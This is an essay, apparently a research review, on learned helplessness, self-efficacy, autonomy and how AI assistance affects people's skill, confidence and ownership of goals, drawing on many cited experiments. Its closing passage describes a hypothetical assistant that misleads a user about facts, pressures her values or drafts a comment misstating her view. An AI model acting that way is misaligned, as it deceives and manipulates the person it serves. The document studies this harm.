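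The evidence so far fitted the original theory, since lack of control might have been what activated the cells. But the inputs that excited the cells were equally strong whether or not the rat could end the shock. When the rat had control, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, sent a further signal that reduced the cells' activity.

Maier's laboratory then interfered with that signal. When the experimenters silenced the prefrontal region during escapable shock, the rats still learned to turn the wheel normally but later behaved like rats that had never had control. When the experimenters activated the region during inescapable shock, the rats later escaped normally when escape was possible. Objective control was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to protect a rat.

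This is striking support for the belief view, if the signal in the prefrontal cortex counts as a belief. Baratta and colleagues think the process is cognitive because it tracks changes in an action's effects, but they don't think it requires conscious thought. A signal in a rat's prefrontal cortex is also very different from a person's answer on a questionnaire.

Control protected the rats only when they learned to use it in a goal-directed way, choosing an action for its result rather than repeating it out of habit whether or not it still worked. Nearly all the early work used males, and later experiments found that control did not protect females. The females turned the wheel as efficiently as the males, but mostly out of habit. Blocking a type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex made them rely more on goal-directed learning, and control then protected them too.

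If helplessness is learned, the remedy is to unlearn it, but if it is the default, a person needs to experience her own actions working. Removing the bad events would still leave her unprepared for the next ones. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, had already found that helpless dogs recovered when experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock. Either theory can explain this result, since the dogs may have been unlearning helplessness or learning control for the first time. The newer theory also explains why rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later, as adults.

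Activating the prefrontal cortex without shock did not produce this lasting protection. Baratta and colleagues therefore suggest that people need to learn control in difficult circumstances, and that therapy should build "better thinking, not better habits". They describe this as speculation, and it assumes that results from rats given electric shocks apply to people in therapy.

Applying the finding about habits to the bookkeeper is a further leap, because her assistant does nothing like shocking her. If the finding did apply, clicking "accept" on each of the assistant's suggestions would do little for her sense of control. Making a decision and seeing the accounts change because of it might do more. Nobody has shown this, but it is a reason to doubt that leaving a person some routine step in the work is enough to keep her feeling in control.

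### What people expect before they have evidence

If animals and people learn that they have control, the next question is how. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, explain that people can lack control even when the same action always leads to the same result. If every button in a lift takes a passenger to the third floor, the result is perfectly predictable but she has no control. If the buttons reliably take her to every floor except the one she needs, she doesn't have much control either.

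The first lift scores zero on channel-capacity empowerment, but only goal-attainment power reflects which floors the passenger might want, because it includes a list of goals.

Huys and colleagues still used predictability in their model because it made the mathematics manageable. They treated helplessness as a *prior*, what a person expects before having much evidence, and showed how it affects the choice to try something new. Suppose a blue slot machine has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. An untried orange machine could pay anything from 1 to 5 points, an average of 3. With one play left, blue is the better choice.

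With two plays left, the choice depends on the prior. Someone who expects machines to be reliable thinks that whatever orange pays first, it will pay again. If it pays 4 or 5 she will stay with it, and if it pays less she will go back to blue. Trying orange first is then worth

3 + (3 × 3.2 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 6.72 points,

compared with 6.4 for playing blue twice. Someone who expects payouts to be pure chance learns nothing from what either machine has paid. She expects 3 points per play from both and has no reason to try the new one. The two people have seen exactly the same payouts, but only the first has a reason to explore.

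Huys and colleagues then had 17 healthy people and 15 people with major depression choose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms, which resembled the yoked dogs' time in the harness, and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected less control, and the link was much stronger in the second half, when control was available. The sample was small, and the healthy participants were paid according to their points while the depressed participants, for ethical reasons, were not. Depressed people are sometimes better than others at judging how much control they have, which complicates any account of depression as a mistaken prior.

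*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) models two estimates of control to explain how helplessness spreads. The first is specific to a situation and is the difference in value between the best and worst actions available there. The second is a general estimate that changes a little after every experience, wherever it happens. An animal in an unfamiliar place has no local estimate, so it can stop trying if years or hours of futile effort have lowered its general one. This is a model tested by simulation, but it makes precise the idea that people bring a belief about control into new situations.

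People could also judge control by comparing two ways of predicting what happens next. Imagine someone at a pedestrian crossing with a button. She could predict the lights from how long they have been red, or she could also take into account whether anyone has pressed. If the presses don't improve her predictions, the button has no influence. In the notation of the empowerment formulas, with S for the present state and S′ for the next one, the influence of her actions is

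H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A),

which is the uncertainty that knowing her action removes.

Neuroscientists tested this idea with a game in which people chose among three colours and then saw one of three shapes. Under a hidden rule, the next shape sometimes depended on the colour they chose and sometimes only on the previous shape. A model that compared these two ways of predicting the shape fitted players' predictions better than one that always took their actions into account. In a further experiment with 54 people, half received electric shocks they could avoid and the others received matched shocks they could not. Those without control over the shocks later needed more evidence before they treated the game as controllable. Their predictions were no less accurate overall, and the game offered no rewards, so a loss of interest in winning can't easily explain the difference. The direct measure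 of whether people thought they had control showed only a weak effect.

When people infer that they have little control, they may also fall back on reflexes. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, had people learn when to press a key for a reward and when to hold back. People tend to press when they see a sign of reward, even when pressing is wrong, and this tendency was stronger when pressing had less influence on the rewards. The effect was small in both experiments, but it suggests that a person who feels powerless may keep acting but with less care, which would not show up in a count of her attempts.

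### Frequent rewards or real influence

People who lack control often also fail more, so frequent failure might be what makes them give up. Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev concluded in 2014 that, in the task they studied, how often people were rewarded did more to prevent helpless behaviour than whether their actions caused the rewards. If they are right, an assistant could keep its user trying just by arranging frequent successes, even if she had no influence over them.

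Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, tried to separate the two. Their 93 participants could move either of two sliders to keep a third inside a target zone. They lost a point for each move and earned five for each moment the third slider was inside the zone. During training, the sliders had a strong and steady influence for some people and a weak and erratic one for others. Independently of this, some people had a wide zone, which made rewards easier to get, and others had a narrow one. In the test, everyone had a strong influence over the third slider.

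People who had trained with little control made an estimated 4.6 fewer moves in the test and improved more slowly. The width of the zone had no clear effect on the number of moves. This counts against the claim about frequent rewards, but it is not conclusive, because each person had the same zone in training and in the test, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of past rewards. The training with little control also combined weak influence with a lot of random noise, and either could have discouraged people.

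The results also fit poorly with the belief view. A wide zone raised people's ratings of their control from 3.85 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 10, about as much as real influence did, but it did not make them act more. Adding those ratings and four other measures did not improve predictions of how many moves a person would make. People who made many moves that did not affect their reward later made more moves in the test, yet they rated their control lower.

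A defender of the belief view can reply that people's ratings do not capture the expectation that guides their choices. Huys and colleagues inferred that expectation from what people did, and it may differ from what people say. But if belief is whatever makes a person try, then the claim that belief decides whether they try is true by definition and explains nothing. The defender needs a way to identify the belief that doesn't depend on the behaviour. Hiroto's instructions are a good example, since he chose them before he saw what people did.

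Even if belief determines whether people try, it cannot guarantee that they will succeed. The shopkeeper already has all the confidence he should have according to the belief view, and more would only give him less reason to start revising his plans again.

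## The case for competence

The shopkeeper is confident enough to act but no longer acts well. Albert Bandura argued in *Self-efficacy* (1977) that people need both the ability to do something and the belief that they can do it. Confidence achieves nothing without skill, and people tend not to use skills they doubt they have. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982), he observed that people often perform badly even when they know full well what to do.

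On the competence view, a person controls what she has learned to do and knows she can do. An assistant that weakens her skill therefore reduces her control, however much work it completes.

Bandura separated self-efficacy both from the belief that an action would work and from locus of control. A child who believes that her marks in arithmetic depend entirely on her own skill has an internal locus of control, but if she can't follow the arithmetic, that belief gives her reason to be demoralised.

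People can give up for two different reasons, and Bandura complained that the theory of learned helplessness covered only one. That theory traced giving up to an unresponsive world, where the remedy is to make the world respond. A person who doubts her own ability needs instead to build the skill and find out that she has it. The bookkeeper seems to have given up more from self-doubt, since her assistant could complete everything she starts. She may doubt that she can ask for the right thing, or tell whether the answer is right. Giving her access to more results would not remove those doubts.

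### Where the belief comes from

Bandura listed four sources of self-efficacy: succeeding at something, watching others succeed, being told one can do it, and noticing bodily states such as a racing heart. He held that one's own success, which psychologists now call *mastery experience*, is the strongest source because it is direct evidence of what one can do. People who watch someone else succeed have to infer that they could do it too. Encouragement provides no direct evidence, so a few failures can undo its effect.

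This suggests that praise should not sustain the shopkeeper for long. Bandura predicted that raising people's expectations without helping them perform would lead to failures, which would discredit whoever had encouraged them. Yet the shopkeeper fails half the time and remains confident. One explanation is that people with high self-efficacy blame their failures on too little effort, a poor strategy or unfavourable circumstances, as Bandura reported in *Social cognitive theory* (1999). A shopkeeper who blames a slow season can stay confident and keep his plans.

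Success does not always build self-efficacy either. People learn little about themselves from an easy task, and they may credit a success to the help they had. Bandura expected them to do this more often when they had more help. If he was right, an assistant that does most of the work would do little for its user's confidence, even if every job succeeded.

However, he also thought that succeeding with little effort leads people to conclude that they are able, and an assistant makes success effortless. Whether the assistant raises or lowers a user's confidence may therefore depend on whether the user credits the assistant, as the bookkeeper does, or himself, as the shopkeeper does.

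### The snake experiments

Bandura and his co-workers tested the theory on adults whose fear of snakes disrupted their lives. One group received *participant modeling*, in which a therapist helped them through increasingly frightening contact with a boa constrictor, using whatever aids they needed. By the end, they let the snake crawl freely in their laps, then briefly handled it by themselves. Each person in a second group was paired with someone in the first, and watched the therapist do the same things for as long as that person's treatment lasted. A third group received no treatment.

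Before and after treatment, participants privately marked which of 18 tasks with a snake they thought they could do, and rated how certain they were of each. They then attempted tasks with a different boa and with a corn snake, which looked quite unlike it. People who had handled the snake became more confident and did more in the test than people who had only watched, who in turn did better than the untreated group. Watching changed people a good deal when it was repeated, but little when it was brief.

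Confidence predicted what people would do. Their judgment of whether they could do a task matched their performance on 89% of tasks if they had handled the snake and 86% if they had watched. Everyone who had handled the snake had completed every task during treatment, but some remained doubtful. Bandura used them to compare two ways of predicting who would complete the whole test:

| | Wrong predictions, similar boa | Wrong predictions, corn snake |
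|---|---|---|
| Assuming that anyone who had done it all in treatment would do it again | 28% | 52% |
| Assuming that only those with complete confidence would | 21% | 24% |

With the unfamiliar snake, a person's belief was a much better guide than her record.

One worry is that people who have just said they can touch a snake may feel obliged to touch it. Telch, Bandura and colleagues (1982) tested this in *Social Demand for Consistency and Congruence Between Self-efficacy and Performance* by varying how closely snake phobics felt the experimenters were judging them. This had no significant effect on how they rated their own ability or how much they avoided the snake.

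A more serious limit is that the participants could already make all the movements the tasks required, such as touching a snake. The experiments therefore show how to restore confidence to people who have the ability, which supports the belief view at least as much as the competence view. They offer little guidance on someone like the bookkeeper, who has lost some of her ability.

The order of the treatment matters more for the competence view. Bandura recommended giving people plenty of help at first, then withdrawing it so that they could see what they could do, and then leaving them to practise alone. In *Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery*, Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos compared people who received only the guided treatment with people who also practised alone afterwards. Improvements generalised more widely in those who had practised alone. So heavy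 assistance can build self-efficacy if it ends, but most AI assistants have no stage at which they withdraw it.

### Acting through someone else

Nobody can learn to do everything, and Albert Bandura did not think people should try. His website presents proxy agency as one of three ways in which people exercise influence, along with acting alone and acting together. For example, a patient with appendicitis needs a surgeon to act for her rather than lessons in surgery.

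But Bandura warned in his later work that people also hand over things they could do or learn to do. They may think someone else would do them better, or may not want the work and responsibility. He thought this could stop people developing their own competence and leave them dependent on the ability, power and goodwill of others. The bookkeeper's case fits this warning, since a year of handing over her work has reduced the number of results she can produce alone from 4 to 2.

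How much has she lost? If her skills matter only as a backup, then not much. Suppose the assistant is available for a fraction p of the time. The average number of results within her reach is

16p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 14p,

which is more than her original 4 whenever p is above 1/7. With the assistant available 90% of the time, she has 14.6 results within reach on average. Had she also kept her old skills, she would have 14.8. A defender of the options view could fairly call the difference trivial.

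But the count gives every result equal weight and assumes that the assistant's work is good. Her firm can survive a day without cash forecasts more easily than a missed payroll. If she can no longer prepare a tax return, she may also be unable to tell whether the assistant has prepared it correctly. In that case, her control over the 16 results depends partly on her own competence, because she can't reliably obtain a correct return if she can't recognise one.

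Handing over a task therefore makes most sense when a person can judge the result without being able to produce it, can replace the helper if it fails, and doesn't need the skill for anything else. Adding up columns of figures meets these conditions well, but deciding which customers' debts to write off doesn't, because the decision is hard to check and making it teaches the bookkeeper about her firm. Whether she minds losing a skill also matters, but that depends on her values.

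Help can also strengthen a person's own ability. Bandura cited analyses in which support reduced distress only to the extent that it raised recipients' belief that they could cope. On his account, a good helper shows people how to handle a problem and gives them opportunities to practise.

### When confidence reduces effort

Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues raised a different objection, that believing in their ability can make people try less. They reasoned that people work to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be, so someone who thinks the gap is small will do less to close it.

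*Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002) reports on students playing a deduction game, in which players work out a hidden pattern from the feedback on their guesses. In one study, researchers raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, who then did worse in the next round. In the other, with 104 students, higher self-efficacy made players overconfident about how well they had used the feedback, and they made more logical errors.

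Hundreds of studies had found that confident people perform better, but most compared different people with one another. Vancouver's group tracked the same people from one round to the next. Both findings can be true, since skilled players may be more confident in general, while any one player may get careless when her confidence rises.

Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative Self-Efficacy and Goal Effects Revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) showing that higher self-efficacy goes with better performance. They also argued that people do more than close the gap between their performance and their goals. Someone who reaches a goal often sets a harder one, and people with high self-efficacy set harder goals. Bandura and Locke accepted that some doubt can help a person prepare, but thought it hinders the performance itself.

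Bandura and Locke make the stronger argument about motivation in general, but their reply depends on people setting new goals. The shopkeeper wants the same four results as before and believes he is achieving them. Praise closes the gap he sees between his goals and his results without improving his plans, which closely matches what Vancouver's group described.

### What people can do after using AI

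Experiments on AI assistance can measure how well people perform with it, how well they perform after losing it, and how confident they are. For the bookkeeper, these measures correspond to the 16 results with assistance, the 2 results after losing it, and the attempts she abandons.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways for nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practice mathematics. One group used GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints rather than answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A comparison group had no AI. All the students later took an exam without AI.

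In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, and the rest had only documentation and web search. All then took a quiz on the parts of Trio they had used. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar comparison among 55 people learning to program, who were tested on how much they remembered.

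| | Performance with AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, in Bastani and colleagues | Practice grades 48% higher than without AI | Exam grades 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, in Bastani and colleagues | Practice grades 127% higher | Harm largely absent |
| Shen and Tamkin | About 23 minutes, against 25 without AI (not a significant difference) | Quiz score of about 50%, against 65% |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Average score of 0.89, against 0.69 | 48% accurately recalled a line of their own code, against 85% |

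In all three experiments, people's performance with the assistant was a poor predictor of how well they did without it. GPT Tutor is the clearest case. Its users more than doubled their practice grades but did about as well in the exam as students who had practised alone. Its guardrails prevented a loss of learning but did not produce a gain. GPT-4 also made frequent mistakes in mathematics. A more accurate assistant might mislead students less, or students might rely on it more.

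The experiment with programming students is weaker evidence of lost skill. People remember code they wrote better than code they pasted, and someone can forget a line and still understand the program. But the AI group also scored lower on the whole retention quiz, which included this question, both immediately and at a later test.

How people use the assistant seems to matter. According to InfoQ (2026), the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask for help in the middle phase but not at the end. Those who had asked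 did worse than the others in the final phase. They may have got less practice because they asked for help, or people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly show AI assistance can improve immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or reduced, and that the result depends heavily on how the interaction is designed. The paper does not claim that this proves a widespread loss of learning. Experiments can measure learning, but only in a few people over a short time, and AI companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't show what any of them has learned.

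Records of practice over several years fall somewhere between the two. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern suggestive of AI use was associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those on the team lists of two elite international contests. These contests select for existing skill, so they may favour people who use AI to practise more over those who use it to practise less. The data cannot show whether AI caused the difference.

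AI assistance may erode experts' existing skills as well as keep learners from acquiring new ones. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The study included only examinations that doctors carried out without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

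If AI use caused the fall, even long-established skills can weaken within months. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors knew they were finding fewer adenomas.

### Confidence after using AI

Other studies measured how able people felt. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) had 400 people interpret three poems. Some worked alone, some saw one AI interpretation, and others could see three. After each poem, participants rated their confidence in their ability to interpret it.

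Expert graders rated people's interpretations higher on a five-point scale when they had seen AI interpretations, by an average of about 0.9 points with one and 0.6 with three. Seeing one AI interpretation also raised people's confidence, but only among those who had never taken a college humanities course. Seeing three interpretations did not raise confidence overall, and it lowered confidence among people who had taken such a course. One participant wrote that the AI had interpreted the poem "much better than I could've".

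Bandura's account of learning from others offers an explanation. He reported that people with phobias gained more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an expert do the task with ease. An AI interpretation shows the reader a finished result without any struggle, so reading three of them may make the reader feel outclassed each time.

People who said they had used the AI, or whose wording closely resembled the AI's, performed better but felt less able, like the bookkeeper. People who already felt less able may have relied on the AI more, though. The experiment did not measure skill, because Zhi and colleagues never asked participants to interpret a poem after losing the AI.

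AI can also make people overconfident. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who had used AI in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, including the high achievers, were overly optimistic about their learning. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points better than people who had taken the test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately.

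A person could overestimate the score they achieved with AI, their own skill, or both, and a question about confidence often leaves unclear which is meant. Tran, Harper and Price (2026) ran into this in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, when they interviewed 13 engineering students on an introductory programming course. When they asked one student how confident she was that her effort would pay off, she asked whether they meant with AI or without it.

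Five of the 13 described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI. One rated his confidence at eight with AI and six without it. The student who had asked for clarification said she would probably fail the course if she stopped using AI, but also that she would be more likely to succeed without it because she would be relying on her own knowledge. Tran and colleagues suggest that she may be caught in a loop, in which using AI weakens her ability to work alone and so makes the AI feel more necessary.

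Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this is. The interviewer had shown each volunteer a video of AI writing code before asking about motivation, which may have made their own efforts seem less worthwhile. Most also said that work done with AI felt like less of an accomplishment. But not all were losing confidence. One student used AI only occasionally, to understand something better, because she expected constant use to make her forget faster and become less sure of herself.

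## The case for self-endorsed action

The student who used AI only occasionally, to understand something better, had decided for herself how much to rely on it. On the endorsement view, that decision matters more than how many results she could achieve or how sure she was of achieving them.

The view comes from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed after Deci published experiments on rewards in 1971. In *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (2000), they summarised the theory and proposed that people have three innate psychological needs, which are competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). The theory can therefore accommodate skill and the confidence that Bandura emphasised, but it differs in its account of autonomy as acting in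 a way one endorses.

### From pressure to endorsement

Deci and Ryan sort people's reasons for acting by how fully they endorse them. Suppose a bookkeeper checks the payroll by hand, although her assistant has already done it:

| Kind of motivation | Her reason for checking |
|---|---|
| External | Her manager will cut her bonus if she doesn't |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if she left it to the assistant |
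| Identified | She thinks it is important that people are paid correctly |
| Integrated | Care with other people's money fits everything else she values |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys hunting for errors |

She might also see no reason to check at all, a state that Deci and Ryan call amotivation and that resembles learned helplessness.

Guilt ranks low on this scale even though nobody else is pressing her, because Deci and Ryan also count the pressure she puts on herself.

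A reason can also move down the table over time. She may start checking for the bonus and later come to agree that checking matters, a change called *internalization*. An action can therefore become autonomous even if the idea for it came from someone else.

Researchers often ask people to rate each kind of reason from 1 to 7 and combine the ratings into one score. A common version leaves out integrated reasons and is

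relative autonomy = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external.

Another hypothetical bookkeeper, Anna, hands her ledgers to an assistant because she has thought about it and would rather spend the time with clients. Her ratings are 4 for intrinsic reasons, 6 for identified, 1 for introjected and 2 for external, which gives a score of 8 + 6 − 1 − 4 = 9. A second bookkeeper, Beth, does everything by hand because her manager has banned assistants and she would be ashamed to need one. Her ratings, in the same order, are 1, 2, 5 and 6, which gives 2 + 2 − 5 − 12 = −13.

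The single score can hide differences in motivation. Someone who rates every reason 7 and someone who rates every reason 1 both score zero, although the first is strongly motivated and torn while the second hardly cares.

### Autonomy, independence and control

Beth is more independent than Anna but less autonomous. As Chirkov and Ryan (2001) put it, "autonomy concerns volition, independence concerns nonreliance on others." Someone who willingly relies on an assistant is therefore acting autonomously, while someone forced to be self-reliant is not.

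According to *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024), psychologists who study teenagers first understood autonomy as independence, following a theory that growing up means separating from one's parents. Disputes over how to interpret that separation led researchers to distinguish independence from what they now call volitional functioning, which is autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense. A girl who asks her mother which course to take and agrees with the answer is acting volitionally.

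Autonomy also differs from control over outcomes. A salesman on commission may know exactly how to raise his pay, and so have both objective and perceived control over it. But if the commission is his only reason for phoning strangers all day, he isn't acting autonomously. Writers in this tradition would call his motivation "controlled", meaning pressured, which is confusingly close to the opposite of what the word means in Skinner's work. Conversely, a woman who nurses her father because nobody else can has no alternative, but she may wholly endorse what she is doing.

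### Choices made by other people

People who endorse their own actions seem to be better off outside individualistic societies too. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues, 2003) reports a study of 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. The researchers expected cultural practices to differ between countries, but they expected people who endorsed the practices they followed to be better off in all four. Autonomy in this sense was associated with well-being across the four countries, for both men and women. People had also internalised practices that treat others as equals more fully than practices that rank people.

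The evidence is correlational, and contented people may be more inclined to say they agree with how they live. But the evidence counts against the idea that endorsement is a Western concern. Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) compared the two meanings of autonomy among Chinese adolescents and found that the results did not depend on how collectivistic each adolescent was.

Experiments on choice separate autonomy from independence more sharply. In two studies reported in *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999), some American children chose for themselves and other people chose for the rest. In one study, some children heard that their mothers had chosen for them. Anglo American children were less motivated whenever somebody else chose, whether an authority figure or another child. Asian American children were most motivated when an authority figure or peer they trusted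 chose for them.

Self-determination theory can explain this if the Asian American children endorsed the choices of people they trusted. They would then have been autonomous without choosing anything. Hernandez and Iyengar argue instead, in *What Drives Whom?*, that people from cultures that stress interdependence tend to see agency as belonging to the group, while people from cultures that stress independence see it as coming from the self. On that account, a child whose mother chooses for her has in a sense taken part in the choice.

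The two explanations differ on who is acting, but under both, a person can be motivated by something she didn't choose herself. Measuring motivation alone can't decide between them, so an experimenter would also have to ask the children whether they agreed with the choice and whether they regarded it as partly theirs. Because children already know their mothers and classmates, the results don't show how anyone would respond to a choice made by an AI assistant.

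### Rewards and interest

If an experimenter starts paying someone to solve puzzles she enjoys, she can bring about a new result, namely earning money. Deci and Ryan's theory, unlike the options view, predicts that she may come to see the money as her reason for solving the puzzles, and lose interest when the payments stop.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies of this *undermining effect*. The main measure was free choice, which means whether people carried on with the activity when they no longer had to. The table gives differences between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing studies with different scales:

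| What people received | Effect on free choice |
|---|---|
| A reward for taking part | −0.40 |
| A reward for finishing | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

If persistence follows a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people would persist longer than the average rewarded person. The effects on self-reported interest tended to be smaller, at −0.15 when people were rewarded for taking part and −0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing.

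By contrast, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in 1994 that the negative effects of rewards were limited and that teachers and managers could easily prevent them. Deci and his co-authors called that analysis seriously flawed in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education* (2001). Cameron's group replied the same year with *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*.

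Part of the dispute is how far the laboratory results apply to ordinary life. According to Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005), the early experiments showed undermining when the reward was unnecessary and conspicuous, depended on doing the activity, and went to people who were already interested. A bonus for dull work doesn't meet those conditions, because there is little interest to lose. The effect therefore looks real under particular conditions, but how often schools and offices meet them is still disputable.

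The figure for positive feedback suggests that the assistant's praise may well make the shopkeeper keener on his work. He endorses every plan he carries out, so his autonomy is intact by the standard of self-determination theory, even though half of his plans now fail.

### Goals written by a language model

If people can internalise an aim that someone else proposes, they might also internalise one that a program proposes. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *Optimized but Unowned*. They recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made resolutions for 2026 and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year.

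Chi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to one of two groups. In one group, each person wrote three personal goals based on their reflection, following the SMART checklist (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three such goals from each person's reflection, and the person retyped them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 people returned and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal.

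| | People wrote their own goals | The model wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on the SMART checklist (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Belief that they could achieve the goals (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on two or more of the three goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

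A different language model scored the model's goals higher than the ones people wrote themselves, and human raters who read a sample of 90 agreed. Yet people felt less committed to the model's goals and did less to achieve them. Chi and colleagues had expected clear, well-structured goals to make people at least as confident as goals they had written themselves, but people felt less able to achieve the model's goals, even though they found them less difficult.

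The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low self-efficacy (one standard deviation below average) than among people with high self-efficacy (one above). Chi and colleagues think that people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help. If so, the users who seem to need help most may lose the most from getting it in this form.

The figures for action are self-reports, and people may exaggerate what they have done. There is also some doubt about why the model's goals motivated people less. Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to authorship, since both groups had written the same kind of reflection. But the goals themselves differed too. A model that has read 100 words about someone's year may choose goals that person doesn't much want, which would explain the gap on "what I truly want" as well as authorship does.

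The statistical analysis does not resolve this. Chi and colleagues estimate that ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action. They measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so acting cannot have created it, but a badly chosen goal would reduce both ownership and action. An experiment in which the model reworded goals that people had already chosen would separate authorship from choice. The people who received the model's goals could not edit or reject them, so the results apply to complete delegation, not to the back-and-forth in which many people write with an assistant.

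The endorsement view is consistent with either explanation. Chi and colleagues note that self-determination theory requires only that people can come to endorse the goals they pursue, not that the goals originate with them. In their experiment, most of that internalization did not happen within two weeks.

### Creative work made with AI

Feeling that a piece of work expresses oneself is close to endorsing it. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in three studies to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They then rated how authentic they had felt while making each, for example whether they had felt as if they were wearing a "false-face". In the first two studies, they also rated their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

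| | Authenticity, alone | Authenticity, with AI | Intrinsic motivation, alone | Intrinsic motivation, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (201 Americans) | 6.14 | 4.95 | 4.93 | 4.08 |
| Study 2 (250 Britons) | 6.21 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Study 3 (200 Americans) | 6.15 | 5.30 | not measured | not measured |

All ratings are on scales from 1 to 7. People also reported a little more guilt and shame about work they had made with AI, though on average they felt little of either.

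In the second study, the difference in motivation disappeared when Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort people thought they had put in. People may therefore be less motivated by AI-assisted work because they put less effort into it, and they might feel the same about anything that came easily. The difference in authenticity remained after the same adjustment.

Carson and colleagues attribute that difference to people feeling that their AI-assisted work contained less of their love. In the second study, this feeling statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. In the third, the researchers tried to change the feeling by prompting some people to recall what they had been passionate about in the work they made alone, and others to recall what they had been indifferent to. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly, so the link between the two is still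 only a correlation.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned people to use AI, so they may have recalled different kinds of work, such as a quilt that took all winter when asked about something made alone and a birthday card when asked about something made with AI. The second study gives this worry some support, since 59 people recalled a craft or hobby project made alone and only 25 recalled one made with AI. Among the AI-assisted works, those in which AI had played a larger part felt less authentic, but the correlation was only −0.13, so the extent of AI use explains less than 2% of the differences in authenticity. Carson and colleagues take this to mean that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity, but one would also expect it if people were recalling different kinds of work.

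### Disempowerment in real conversations

These studies asked people how they felt about work that AI had done for them. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked instead at what people ask Claude to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or
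3. her actions do not fit her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting jobs ahead of nature when she cares more about nature. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her view, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

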